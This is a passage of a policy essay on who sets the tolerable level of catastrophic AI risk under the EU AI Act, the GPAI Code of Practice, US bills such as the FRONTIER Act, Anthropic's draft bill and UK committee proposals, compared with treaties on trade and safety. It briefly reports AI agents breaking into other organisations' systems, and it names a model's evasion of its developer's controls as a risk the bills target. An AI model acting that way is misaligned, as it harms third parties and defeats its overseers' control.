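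The Omnibus created another delegated power that depends on a level of protection nobody has stated. Some AI systems are parts of products, such as lifts or toys, that already have their own safety laws. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where those laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act does, and it may limit the Act's requirements in those areas. The overall level of protection must not fall. But there is no common unit for measuring protection under the product laws and the AI Act, so the Commission will have to judge whether, say, a stronger rule against injury makes up for a weaker one against discrimination.

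When Parliament and the Council have made a clear political decision, they have usually written a ban. The Omnibus added one, from December 2026, on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. But a system not designed for this purpose is exempt if it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and either prevent such images or "sufficiently reduce" their likelihood, so someone will still have to decide how much reduction is sufficient.

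### How much systemic risk is acceptable?

In Article 55, Parliament and the Council required companies to assess and mitigate systemic risks but did not specify how far they must go. In Article 56, they added only that the measures in a code of practice should be proportionate and take account of severity and probability.

The next layer is the Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, according to their statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) names the chairs as Yoshua Bengio, Marietje Schaake and Matthias Samwald. The Red Book proposed a similar procedure for chemicals, in which scientists would draft guidelines and a public authority would adopt them. Under that proposal,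 the scientists would tell assessors which judgments to make, whereas the Code's experts mostly told companies to make their own.

In Commitment 4 of the Code, as artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces it, signatories promise to specify "systemic risk acceptance criteria", determine whether their model's risks are acceptable, and decide on that basis whether to proceed. Measure 4.1 explains how:

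1. **Tiers.** For each major type of risk, the company defines measurable levels based on what a model can do. It may add other measures, such as estimates of the risk itself. At least one level must be higher than the model has reached.
2. **Justification.** The company explains why its use of these levels keeps each risk, and the risk overall, acceptable.
3. **Safety margin.** The company leaves room for error, for example because testers may have missed an ability, the model may improve after the test, or attackers may get around the safeguards.

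If the risk is unacceptable, Measure 4.2 requires the company to take appropriate action before proceeding, such as adding safeguards or holding the model back.

These requirements are better than anything most companies had published, and they closely follow the chain from tolerance to release decision. They also address uncertainty, which the Act hardly mentions. The chapter's opening principles go further on the burden of proof, stating that a company will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods unless it can "conclusively" rule out systemic risk with a simpler one (*Safety and Security Chapter* (2025)).

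However, the level of risk from which a company measures its safety margin has to be set separately. Suppose company A promises stronger safeguards once a model raises a beginner's chance of completing a dangerous laboratory task by 10 percentage points. With a margin of 2 points, it acts at 8. Company B sets its level at 30 points with a margin of 10, so it acts at 20. If both have a model that adds 15 points, only A must strengthen its safeguards, even though B has the larger margin.

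METR (2025) published a template for the document in which a company sets out its approach. It is based mainly on the Code, mixes example wording with placeholders, and includes a section on how the company will determine whether risk is acceptable. Another section covers "similarly safe or safer models", which the Code allows a company to test less if it can show that they are no riskier than a reference model whose risks are acceptable. This comparison keeps risk from rising from one release to the next, but it makes the first acceptance decision more important because later models can inherit it. A later 2025 version of the template refers to "appropriate safety margins" (METR). Giving a figure in either the Code or the template would have meant making the choice that Article 55 left open.

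The Commission can challenge a company's choice. If it thought B had accepted too much risk, it could argue that B had not adequately mitigated that risk. The Commission would need its own view of what is acceptable, so the tolerance would develop case by case, like much of competition law, and might eventually become a consistent standard. But the Act protects trade secrets and confidential business information, so the public might learn that the Commission had required better safeguards without learning how much risk it had accepted.

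Article 290 does little here, although it was meant to keep choices like this one with the legislature. It limits what legislators may delegate to the Commission, but Parliament and the Council did not formally delegate the level of acceptable risk to anyone. They gave companies a duty and left its extent open. A court could annul a delegated act that settled an essential element, but no such act exists. If the Commission found the Code inadequate and imposed common rules under Article 56(9), those rules might state a level, and a challenger could then argue that only the legislature may set it.

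### Acceptable residual risk in high-risk systems

The AI Act also regulates *high-risk* systems, which it defines by their use. They include software that ranks job applicants, helps border officials or decides which emergency patients doctors should see first. Most could cause less severe harm than the models with systemic risk, but the Act handles risk tolerance in much the same way.

Article 9(5) requires safeguards such that the residual risk "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify who judges. In most cases it is the company, which runs the risk management process and may certify its own compliance. The company must first eliminate or reduce risks as far as technically feasible through the system's design, then control what remains and inform the organisations that use the system. Article 9(8) also requires the company to test the system against "probabilistic thresholds"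 that suit the system's purpose. The law does not set these thresholds, so the company must define them before testing.

Suppose a company sells software that ranks emergency patients, and a hospital sees 5,000 seriously ill patients a year. If the company tolerates missing 1 in 1,000 of them, the hospital can expect five misses a year. At 1 in 200, it can expect 25. Both thresholds suit the software's purpose in some sense, and a stricter one may delay other patients by marking too many as urgent.

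*Harmonised standards* are supposed to supply the detail. The Commission asks European standards organisations, mainly CEN and CENELEC, to write a technical standard. If the Commission accepts the standard and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it is presumed to comply with the law. The organisations are private associations whose members are national standards bodies, and industry experts do much of the drafting.

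In *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote that standardisation is arguably where the real rule-making would happen. Companies may in theory ignore a standard, but following it is usually cheaper and safer than proving compliance another way. They also pointed out that the standards bodies had little experience with fundamental rights, that consumer groups and others struggle to take part, and that Parliament cannot veto a standard. The usual defence is that standards are voluntary and the Commission checks them before they have legal effect. The Court of Justice has moved some way towards the critics' position, ruling in 2016 that harmonised standards form part of EU law and in 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in free access to them.

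Standards bodies may also decline to set a level. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, requires manufacturers to establish criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify acceptable levels. If the AI standard follows this precedent, the decision will again rest with the company. If it sets a level, a private committee will have made a choice that is political under the Court's own test. CEN and CENELEC would then be rather like the private scrap-metal bodies in Meroni, except that the Commission must approve their work and companies may still use other methods.

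The Commission's original proposal required companies to reduce risks "as far as possible". In *Acceptable Risks in Europe's Proposed AI Act*, Fraser and Bello y Villarino (2023) considered this unworkable, since a company can nearly always do a little more, and preferred a draft from Parliament that introduced reasonableness. The concept comes from negligence law, where a precaution is reasonable if its burden is not out of proportion to the risk it removes. For example, a safeguard that costs €200,000 a year and lowers the yearly chance of a €10 million harm from 5 to 2 percent prevents €300,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth requiring. At €400,000 it would not be, at least in purely financial terms. The adopted phrase, "technically feasible", could require the safeguard at either price if read literally.

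Fraser and Bello y Villarino did not think companies could be trusted to do these calculations alone. They wanted detailed guidance or involvement from regulators and a real say for the people affected. The calculation depends on the value placed on a death or an unjust refusal of asylum, and a company would benefit from a low value.

Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the Act confuses trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. Experts may find a system's risks acceptable while the people subject to it have good reasons not to trust it or the institution that uses it. Their *Three Pathways for Standardisation and Ethical Disclosure by Default* (2024) proposes that standards leave ethical questions open and require companies to disclose the information others need to settle them.

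Disclosure works well for the emergency software, because a hospital that knows how often each version fails can choose between them, and local patients can object. It works less well for catastrophic risk. People cannot reduce their own exposure to a biological weapon that somebody designs with a model on another continent, so someone has to set one tolerance for everybody.

The Act lets public officials correct privately made standards and judgments that allow too much risk, but only after they have found the risk. Under Article 82, a national authority can require further measures from a company whose system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, fundamental rights or another public interest. The Commission then decides whether the authority was right. If the failure stems from a standard, the Commission can also start a procedure against that standard.

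### The case for leaving the level open

While estimates of catastrophic risk remain unreliable, a numerical risk limit in the Act might achieve little. A code that requires companies to define risk levels, explain them and report to a regulator may produce evidence that a later legislature could use to set a sensible limit.

Legislation is also slow. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* dates the Commission's wider proposal to 19 November 2025 and the amended law to 27 July 2026. Eight months is quick by EU standards, but it was long enough for companies to release several new models. High-risk systems also have such varied uses that one acceptable error rate could hardly suit exam marking, border control and emergency medicine.

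These arguments are persuasive for test scores and safeguards, which the legislature should leave to others anyway, but weaker for the broader choices. Even without knowing the probabilities, the legislators could have said how severe a catastrophe must be, whether a company or the Commission bears the burden of proof, and whether a company may point to an equally dangerous rival. If speed was the concern, they could have let the Commission propose a tolerance and required Parliament and the Council to vote on it every few years.

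Leaving the details to others has also delayed the law's requirements for high-risk systems. The technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise these systems. The Omnibus gives these delays as the reason for postponing the requirements from August 2026 to December 2027 for most systems, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The postponement spares companies an unclear duty, but it leaves the people whom the requirements protect without them for another 12 to 16 months.

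### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. In *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Stan (2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine their providers. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which is more than the alternative maximum of €15 million for any company with a turnover above €500 million. Models that were on sale before August 2025 have a transition period, so two equally dangerous models may face different obligations because of their release dates.

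The Commission sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as the 24th, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as the 29th. Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Mätzler, whose firm represents model providers in the EU, adds that providers of models with systemic risk also had to answer questions about Article 55.

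Most of these subjects are safeguards and procedures. They help the Commission check whether a company follows its own criteria, which doesn't require deciding whether the criteria are strict enough. The questions on Article 55 may have gone further, since a company can hardly explain how it mitigates systemic risk without saying something about when it stops. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can itself evaluate the model.

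The Commission sharpened its public statements after OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' systems. On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told providers to get their models under control and said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents. Regnier did not indicate how likely or severe a harm would have to be for the Commission to take these steps.

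In October the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies to its requests. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), it had not named the companies, some of which were Chinese, and the requests did not in themselves mean that anyone had broken the law. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission was drawing on recommendations from a scientific panel and advising companies on how to evaluate their models and how long to spend on it. The advice about time matters because testers with only a week to examine a model will miss more than those with two months.

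Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* reports that the panel has 60 independent experts and that the Commission has also appointed a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of the University of Oxford. Under the Act, the panel can issue a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk, and the Commission may then designate or evaluate the model. But the panel cannot set a threshold or stop a release, and the Commission keeps control of the instruments.

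The first formal decisions may show more about the level of risk the Commission accepts than any fine would. Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam told Help Net Security, in *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), that he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thought an order to stop using a system until its provider proved compliance could hurt more than a fine. Before lifting such an order, the Commission would have to decide how much proof was enough.

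The public has few ways to influence that decision. The Commission opened three reporting channels when enforcement began. Employees and contractors can report a model provider anonymously, and companies that build products on someone else's model can complain about that model's provider. The third accepts complaints from anyone, but Help Net Security notes that it does not cover model providers' obligations under Articles 53 to 55. A citizen can use it to report an unlabelled chatbot, but not to argue that a company has accepted too much systemic risk.

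## How American and British law and bills divide the decisions

American lawmakers have been more specific than the EU about how much harm counts as an AI catastrophe. California and New York set the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the leading federal proposals use the same threshold. American lawmakers are much vaguer about what probability of such an event is acceptable. Britain has no frontier AI law, but in 2026 two parliamentary committees proposed different ways of dividing the decisions.

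| Text | Who sets severity? | Who sets probability? | Who chooses the means? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), RAISE Act (New York), SB 315 (Illinois) | Legislature | Developer | Developer |
| SB 813 (California bill) | Nobody, in numbers | Licensed private bodies, with official approval | Licensed private bodies |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Congress | Licensed verifiers, under a rule that benefits must outweigh risk | Developers and verifiers, within Commerce Department rules |
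| Anthropic's draft bill | Congress | A judge, who decides whether a risk is "imminent" | Developers and evaluators |
| Amodei's five principles | Left open | Authorities, who may block "unacceptable" risk | Legislature for a waiting period, authorities and evaluators for most of the rest |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (bill) | Congress, by naming a class of systems | Congress, at zero | Whoever decides which systems belong to the class |
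| *Guardrails for Growth* (Commons committee) | Ministers | Ministers | Unclear |
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Parliament for banned uses, otherwise mostly the regulator | The same | Regulator |

### Fifty people or $1 billion

The three state laws mainly require disclosure. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a framework that includes the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The law's only guidance on probability is that it covers "foreseeable and material" risks. This determines which risks a company must consider but sets no upper limit on them. A company can accept any level of risk and still comply, as long as it follows its own framework and reports truthfully.

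New York came closer to setting a limit. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in 2025, would have forbidden companies to release a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The legislature would have left regulators and courts to decide how much risk was unreasonable, but at least someone outside the company could have refused a release. The amended act follows California's approach instead.

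A company that sets its own risk tolerance can also keep one document to comply with the law and another to guide its real decisions. The newsletter thezvi makes this complaint about Anthropic, which wrote a framework to satisfy SB 53 in addition to its existing safety policy.

The state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, finds no strong technical basis for either threshold. In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model to pass 10²⁶, and the research group Epoch AI expects more than 200 models to do so by 2030. Developers can also derive a smaller model from a large one and keep much of its ability for a fraction of the computation. The state threshold may therefore cover many harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

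### The FRONTIER Act's test for acceptable risk

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go further than the state laws and replace parts of them. Jay Obernolte's office (2026) announced the bill on 23 July with three sponsors from each party. LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed it as pending in committee in September.

The bill keeps the 50-person and $1 billion thresholds, and it also defines what is acceptable. Precautions must be good enough that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Unlike the state laws, the bill therefore gives a political instruction about how to weigh benefits against harms. But it makes the tolerated probability depend on how useful the model is.

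Suppose a model brings society $20 billion of benefits a year and could cause a catastrophe that would cost $1 trillion. If a verifier compares expected values, the benefits outweigh the risk as long as the yearly chance of catastrophe is below 2 percent, which is 200 times the limit in the illustrative remit. Doubling the benefits would double the tolerated risk. Because the test applies to each model separately, five such models could together create a yearly risk of almost 10 percent if their risks were independent.

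A company can also pass the test without adding a safeguard that is worth its cost. At a yearly risk of 1 percent, the model's expected harm is $10 billion, so it already passes. A safeguard that cost $1 billion and halved the risk would prevent $5 billion of expected harm, but the definition would not require it. The reasonableness test from negligence law, which some scholars wanted in the EU's AI Act, would require the safeguard.

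Verifiers could apply the definition more strictly, for example by giving extra weight to irreversible disasters, but they would then be choosing part of the risk tolerance themselves. They would also have to put a value on lives and on benefits such as new medicines.

Congress would also set the baseline for marginal risk, which is another value judgment. The bill excludes harm from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than a general-purpose AI model. A company therefore could not excuse its model by pointing to what a rival's chatbot already reveals. The rule is less clear for help with weapons, which counts only if it "is not publicly available", because a rival's model might make that help publicly available.

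Most other decisions would fall to companies and officials in five steps:

1. **Rules.** A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security writes minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks within 180 days.
2. **Thresholds.** Each large developer identifies the risk thresholds it will use.
3. **Methods.** Private bodies called *independent verification organisations* propose tests and metrics. The Under Secretary licenses a body only after finding every element of its plan adequate.
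4. **Assessment.** At least every six months, a verifier judges whether a very large developer's precautions are acceptable and recommends corrections.
5. **Emergency.** A verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary may suspend the model's development, internal use or release.

The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office says that a provisional emergency order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding.

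If a model failed the verifier's test but did not pose an imminent risk, the company would have 14 days to describe how it would respond, and the verifier would give an opinion on whether the response was adequate. The bill's fines for this part of the process, up to $1 million a day, apply to breaches of duties such as hiring a verifier, giving it access and filing reports, but not to failing to reach an acceptable level of risk. Whether a company had to follow the verifier's advice might therefore depend on the Under Secretary's regulations.

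The verifier requirement would also depend on company size, applying only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A well-funded newcomer with little revenue would be exempt even if its model were equally dangerous, so nobody would apply the benefit test to it.

The Under Secretary could raise the bill's computation threshold but not lower it. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations in 2026 would take 2.5 × 10²⁵ in 2028 and fall outside the law. The European Commission can lower its threshold in response.

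### Regulatory markets

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argue that legislatures lack the technical knowledge to turn public demands into detailed rules, while companies that regulate themselves do not answer to the public. They propose that a government set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators, and that companies be required to buy regulatory services from one of them. The regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and the government would withdraw the licence of any that failed to deliver the outcomes.

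This resembles the division between goals and instruments, with several competing firms in place of one central bank. It would suit self-driving cars, because a government could set a maximum number of deaths per billion miles and soon tell from crash statistics which private regulators were meeting it.

SB 813, which a California senator introduced in 2025, borrowed the licensing but made participation voluntary. Its original version let the state's attorney general approve private bodies that could certify AI models, and a certified developer gained some protection against lawsuits. The attorney general had to consider whether a body's plan ensured "acceptable" mitigation of risk. The bill did not express the acceptable level of risk as a probability, so the private bodies would have proposed both that level and the means of achieving it.

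The FRONTIER Act is closer to Hadfield and Clark's proposal because it would require very large developers to hire a licensed body. Fathom, which supports the bill, praises it for setting one public standard while letting competing verifiers improve their methods. But these verifiers would be more like auditors than regulators, since they would assess and recommend without issuing binding rules. It would also be hard to judge verifiers by counting outcomes. A verifier would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to reach acceptable levels, but a model that created a 5 percent risk of catastrophe would most likely cause none, so the verifier's record would look perfect.

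Competition can make matters worse when results are this hard to see. Suppose each of five verifiers has an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model. The chance that at least one would approve it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 percent, and a developer that can find out in advance which way each is leaning can choose one that will approve. The conservative newsletter amuseonx warns that developers could shop for an agreeable evaluator in this way. It also warns of the opposite problem, that only a few firms will qualify and developers will wait months for an appointment.

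The bill offers some protection, since verifiers would have to be independent of the AI industry and the Under Secretary could order a further assessment to check a finding. But it would also make verifiers immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had engaged in wilful misconduct, which would remove one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful. Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, wants mandatory government review instead. That would prevent shopping for verifiers, but a government reviewer would need the same missing number.

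### From "unacceptable" to "imminent"

Anthropic has supported three different tests for stopping a model. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed one of them in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026. He wrote that government should be able to block models that present "unacceptable risks" in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, either an agency like the Federal Aviation Administration or a regulatory market could do the testing.

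The bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October used a much narrower test. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of crossing the 50-person or $1 billion threshold through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or evasion of its developer's controls. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* explains that the Commerce Department could not block the model on its own authority and would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to do so.

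The words "unacceptable" and "imminent" can produce opposite decisions. Most people would call a 5 percent chance of disaster over the next five years unacceptable, but a judge could reasonably find that it was not imminent. The judge would then be setting the risk tolerance by interpreting a timing requirement, despite being neither an elected politician nor an AI expert.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft might make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already is. Recent events give this some support. US export controls forced Anthropic to suspend access to two models from 12 June until the government lifted the restrictions on 30 June (The News International, *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*). The draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. That restriction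 is defensible because the government had published no level of risk that would justify such a suspension, and a judge offers protection against political favouritism. But a published risk tolerance would address that problem more directly than a ban on intervention.

Anthropic promised to revise its draft AI safety bill, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes the bill as an early draft and one of several competing proposals.

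On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) gives the fullest account of them:

1. **Risk assessment.** Developers assess risk before training a new frontier model, using it internally or releasing it.
2. **Testing and audits.** A government agency or an approved third party tests models, and the authorities can block one that poses an unacceptable risk.
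3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators get access similar to an employee's.
4. **A waiting period.** Developers wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successor. The responsible agency can extend the wait.
5. **Matching standards.** The authorities can stop the training or use of a model whose safeguards are too weak for its abilities.

The principles restore the word "unacceptable" but still attach no probability to it. Their most precise figure is for the waiting period, which is an instrument. This is like a parliament fixing how long a central bank must wait between interest rate changes without setting an inflation target. A fixed wait is easy to enforce and gives people time to study a new model. But experts are better placed to judge whether 60 days is enough, because that depends on how quickly testers can find a problem and how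 fast models are improving. Andrew Yoon of the safety group CivAI considers the proposed periods too short, according to Common Dreams.

The texts therefore only partly support the expectation that American lawmakers fix the severity of harm and describe its acceptable probability with an adjective. Anthropic's draft fits that expectation well. The state laws fix severity but don't limit probability, even in words, and Amodei's principles don't fix severity or limit probability. The FRONTIER Act uses a rule instead of an adjective, but the rule's result varies by model. None of these texts states a maximum probability.

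### A ban, or voluntary promises

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar propose zero risk tolerance for one class of AI. According to Common Dreams, their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual capabilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules exist.

The best argument for this approach is that nobody can estimate the risk well enough to set any other limit. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that regulating models one by one will fail because neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's future dangers. Official approval could then reassure the public without making anyone safer. This is a serious objection to a permit system if two honest teams' estimates can differ by a factor of 81, as in the earlier four-step example.

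But a ban also needs experts to interpret it. Computers already surpass people at some intellectual tasks, so somebody has to decide how many tasks a system must surpass people at, and by how much, before the ban applies. As with the Delaney clause on food additives, the strictness of the zero limit would depend on the test. The ban would also leave later federal rules to settle how much risk to accept from systems just short of superintelligence. Amodei objects that a pause is infeasible and could let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. This disagreement is partly about facts and partly about which danger is worse, so elected politicians should settle it.

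President Trump has opposed binding limits. CNA reports that his administration has relied mainly on voluntary pledges and executive orders, and that he dismissed people calling for a slowdown as "negative forces". Vice President JD Vance has been less categorical, saying in September that the administration wanted to "regulate smartly", but he was uneasy that leading AI companies were the ones asking for rules.

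When a government declines to legislate, companies set their own risk tolerance most of the time. The government can still intervene, as the June suspension showed, but it has no stated goal for doing so. Supporters of this policy can argue that early rules would protect established firms and soon become outdated. Rules that prescribe instruments are more likely to become outdated than rules that set a tolerance, because a tolerance need not change whenever a new model appears.

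The politics may shift in January 2027, when Democrats take control of both houses of Congress, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Trump could still veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds majority in each house.

### What the Supreme Court lets Congress delegate

Unlike the EU treaties, the US Constitution, as the Supreme Court has interpreted it, only weakly reserves essential choices for the legislature. Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. In *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* (2001), the Court upheld a law that required the EPA to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health", and held that Congress did not have to specify how much of a harm is too much. The Court applied the same test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), and the FRONTIER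 Act's rule that benefits must outweigh risk would probably satisfy it.

Congress would still do well to word any delegation clearly. The Court expects clear authorisation for agency decisions of great economic and political importance, and since 2024 judges have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. Private verifiers are less of a problem if they only advise. In *Consumers' Research*, the Court accepted a private company's role in calculating a telephone charge because the public agency kept the final decision.

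Protecting experts from dismissal is harder. The Supreme Court ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress could not stop the president from dismissing the single head of a powerful regulatory agency at will. A 1935 precedent had protected members of expert commissions, but in 2025 the Court let Trump keep two members of such bodies out of office while they challenged their dismissals. It distinguished the Federal Reserve as a "uniquely structured, quasi-private entity" with its own history. A new AI commission would have no such history, so Congress could not count on giving it the Fed's independence. The FRONTIER Act does not attempt to create such independence. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary and could issue an emergency order without the Under Secretary's agreement.

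American law makes it difficult to separate goals, which politicians would set, from instruments, which experts would choose. Congress may leave the risk tolerance to an agency, but it has much less power to protect the agency's choice of tests and safeguards from the president.

### Two proposals in Britain

Britain's AI Security Institute is a respected technical body that tests models developers choose to share. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* notes that the Institute has no statutory power, and that regulators cannot test a system before release or prevent the release of one that poses unacceptable risks.

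In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee proposed a three-way division in *Guardrails for Growth*. According to a summary by the technology law society SCL, ministers would decide what risks society should accept, because they are accountable to Parliament. The Institute would supply technical evidence. A separate regulator would enforce the resulting requirements, with powers to demand independent verification, pause high-risk training, prohibit deployment and suspend services.

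The committee listed ten weaknesses in British safeguards, including the lack of defined unacceptable harms and risk thresholds. Developers had told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but they applied different thresholds and judged their own compliance. The committee also thought the public was entitled to know who was responsible for setting and enforcing the limits, what evidence supported them and how anyone could challenge them.

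This text assigns the tolerance to politicians more clearly than any other in the table, but it is less clear about who chooses the instruments. Suppose ministers decide that the yearly chance of an AI-assisted biological attack must stay below 1 in 10,000. Someone then has to choose a capability threshold and decide how many attacks the safeguards must stop. If ministers choose, they could lower the standard for a favoured company without changing the published tolerance. If the Institute only advises and the regulator only enforces, neither can choose instruments as freely as the Bank of England sets interest rates. The natural solution would be to let the regulator set technical requirements based on the Institute's published advice.

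If the Institute is separate from the regulator, its testers do not issue penalties, so they have less reason to adjust a finding to fit an enforcement decision. Outsiders can also see when the regulator departs from the testers' evidence. But the Red Book found no clear benefit in such a separation for chemicals, and the AI regulator would still need enough experts of its own to understand and question the Institute's results.

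The Joint Committee on Human Rights had recommended a simpler structure in September, with a single independent body to oversee AI, set codes of practice and punish wrongdoing. The committee's chair, Alex Sobel, said this regulator should also "set policy". Some uses of AI would be illegal, after a public consultation on the details, and others would need prior approval. The public would find a single body easier to approach than today's many separate regulators, and it could respond to a new danger without waiting for ministers. It would also have considerable goal independence, unless Parliament wrote the level of acceptable risk into the law.

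The two committees may have differed because they were partly concerned with different harms. Courts and regulators have long experience of deciding whether an action violates privacy or discriminates unfairly. Parliament can also ban a manipulative technique without estimating how often it would cause harm. Courts and regulators have no comparable body of decisions on rare catastrophes, so the case for an explicit instruction from ministers or Parliament is stronger there.

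The government had put neither model into law when the Commons committee reported, and the Institute still relied on voluntary cooperation. The committee called for an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. The prime minister has proposed an international compact on AI, but the committee warned that seeking agreement abroad must not delay domestic safeguards.

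## Treaties in which states set the level and a technical body sets the means

A country that limits catastrophic AI risk at home is still exposed to models that other countries allow. Governments have faced similar problems with animal diseases, ozone-depleting chemicals, aircraft and ships. Their treaties separate political decisions from technical ones in different ways.

| Agreement | Who sets the level of protection | Who chooses the means | Vote needed to change the rules | Usual speed |
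|---|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization (WTO) agreement on food safety and animal and plant diseases | Each state | The same state, on the basis of a risk assessment | None for a state's own level and measures | Six months' notice, or none in an emergency |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer | All parties together | The parties set a schedule, and each state decides how to meet it | Two-thirds, with majorities of both developing and developed countries, if consensus fails | About a year from proposal to binding rule |
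| Chicago Convention on aviation | Each state, above common minimum standards | National regulators and airlines | Two-thirds of a council of states, though a majority of all members can reject the change | About two years |
| SOLAS convention on ship safety | Governments, through the International Maritime Organization (IMO) | Private classification societies | Two-thirds of governments present, though objections from over a third of all parties, or from those with half the world's tonnage, block it | At least 18 months |

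### Australia's salmon ban

The Jean Monnet Program (2025) describes the basic aim of the WTO agreement as preserving each government's right to choose its level of health protection, without letting governments misuse that right to protect their own producers. A government may aim higher than international standards such as Codex's, but it must base its measures on a risk assessment and may not restrict trade more than its chosen level requires.

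Australia's ban on fresh, chilled and frozen salmon, meant to keep out fish diseases, tested these rules when Canada complained to the WTO. In 1996 Australian officials described five options, ranging from heat treatment to gutting the fish. A panel of WTO judges assumed that Australia's level of protection was at least as high as what its existing rule achieved. It then asked whether a milder option would achieve as much.

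In 1998 the WTO Appellate Body rejected the method of inferring a government's level of protection from the measure it adopts. Its report calls the level an "objective" and the measure an "instrument" for attaining it. The level comes first, and only the government concerned may choose it. Australia had described its level as "very conservative" but not zero risk, whereas a complete ban reflected zero risk. If judges always inferred the level from the measure, any ban would look necessary, because no milder measure could provide the same protection.

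Governments must choose a level, but they do not have to express it as a number. If a government leaves its level too vague for judges to apply the agreement, the judges may infer the level from the measure. Suppose a similar rule applied to an AI law that required "acceptable" risk without defining the term. If the regulator approved models with an estimated yearly risk of 1 in 1,000, a court could treat that figure as the level the legislature had chosen, even if most legislators would have rejected it.

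The Appellate Body found Australia's phrase precise enough, although the phrase was no more numerical than the adjectives in American AI bills. The judges lacked the facts to decide whether any of the milder options would reach Australia's level of protection. The ban failed on other grounds, partly because Australia was much less strict about other fish that could carry disease. Australia therefore had to change its instrument but could keep its level of protection. In July 1999 it replaced the ban with import guidelines, and a later panel upheld nearly all of them, as Matthew Taylor recounts in an article on the case.

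International judges scrutinise a government's technical assessments. In a later dispute over apples from New Zealand, the Appellate Body required the panel to judge for itself whether a milder measure would achieve Australia's level of protection, even though Australia's experts had assessed this. IELP Blog's *Australia* (2010) notes that this is less deferential than some people might like. India later lost a case over its ban on American farm products, which it had justified by the risk of avian flu. According to IELP Blog's *Identifying the Appropriate Level of Protection (SPS)* (2015), India's appeal centred on how to identify its level of protection.

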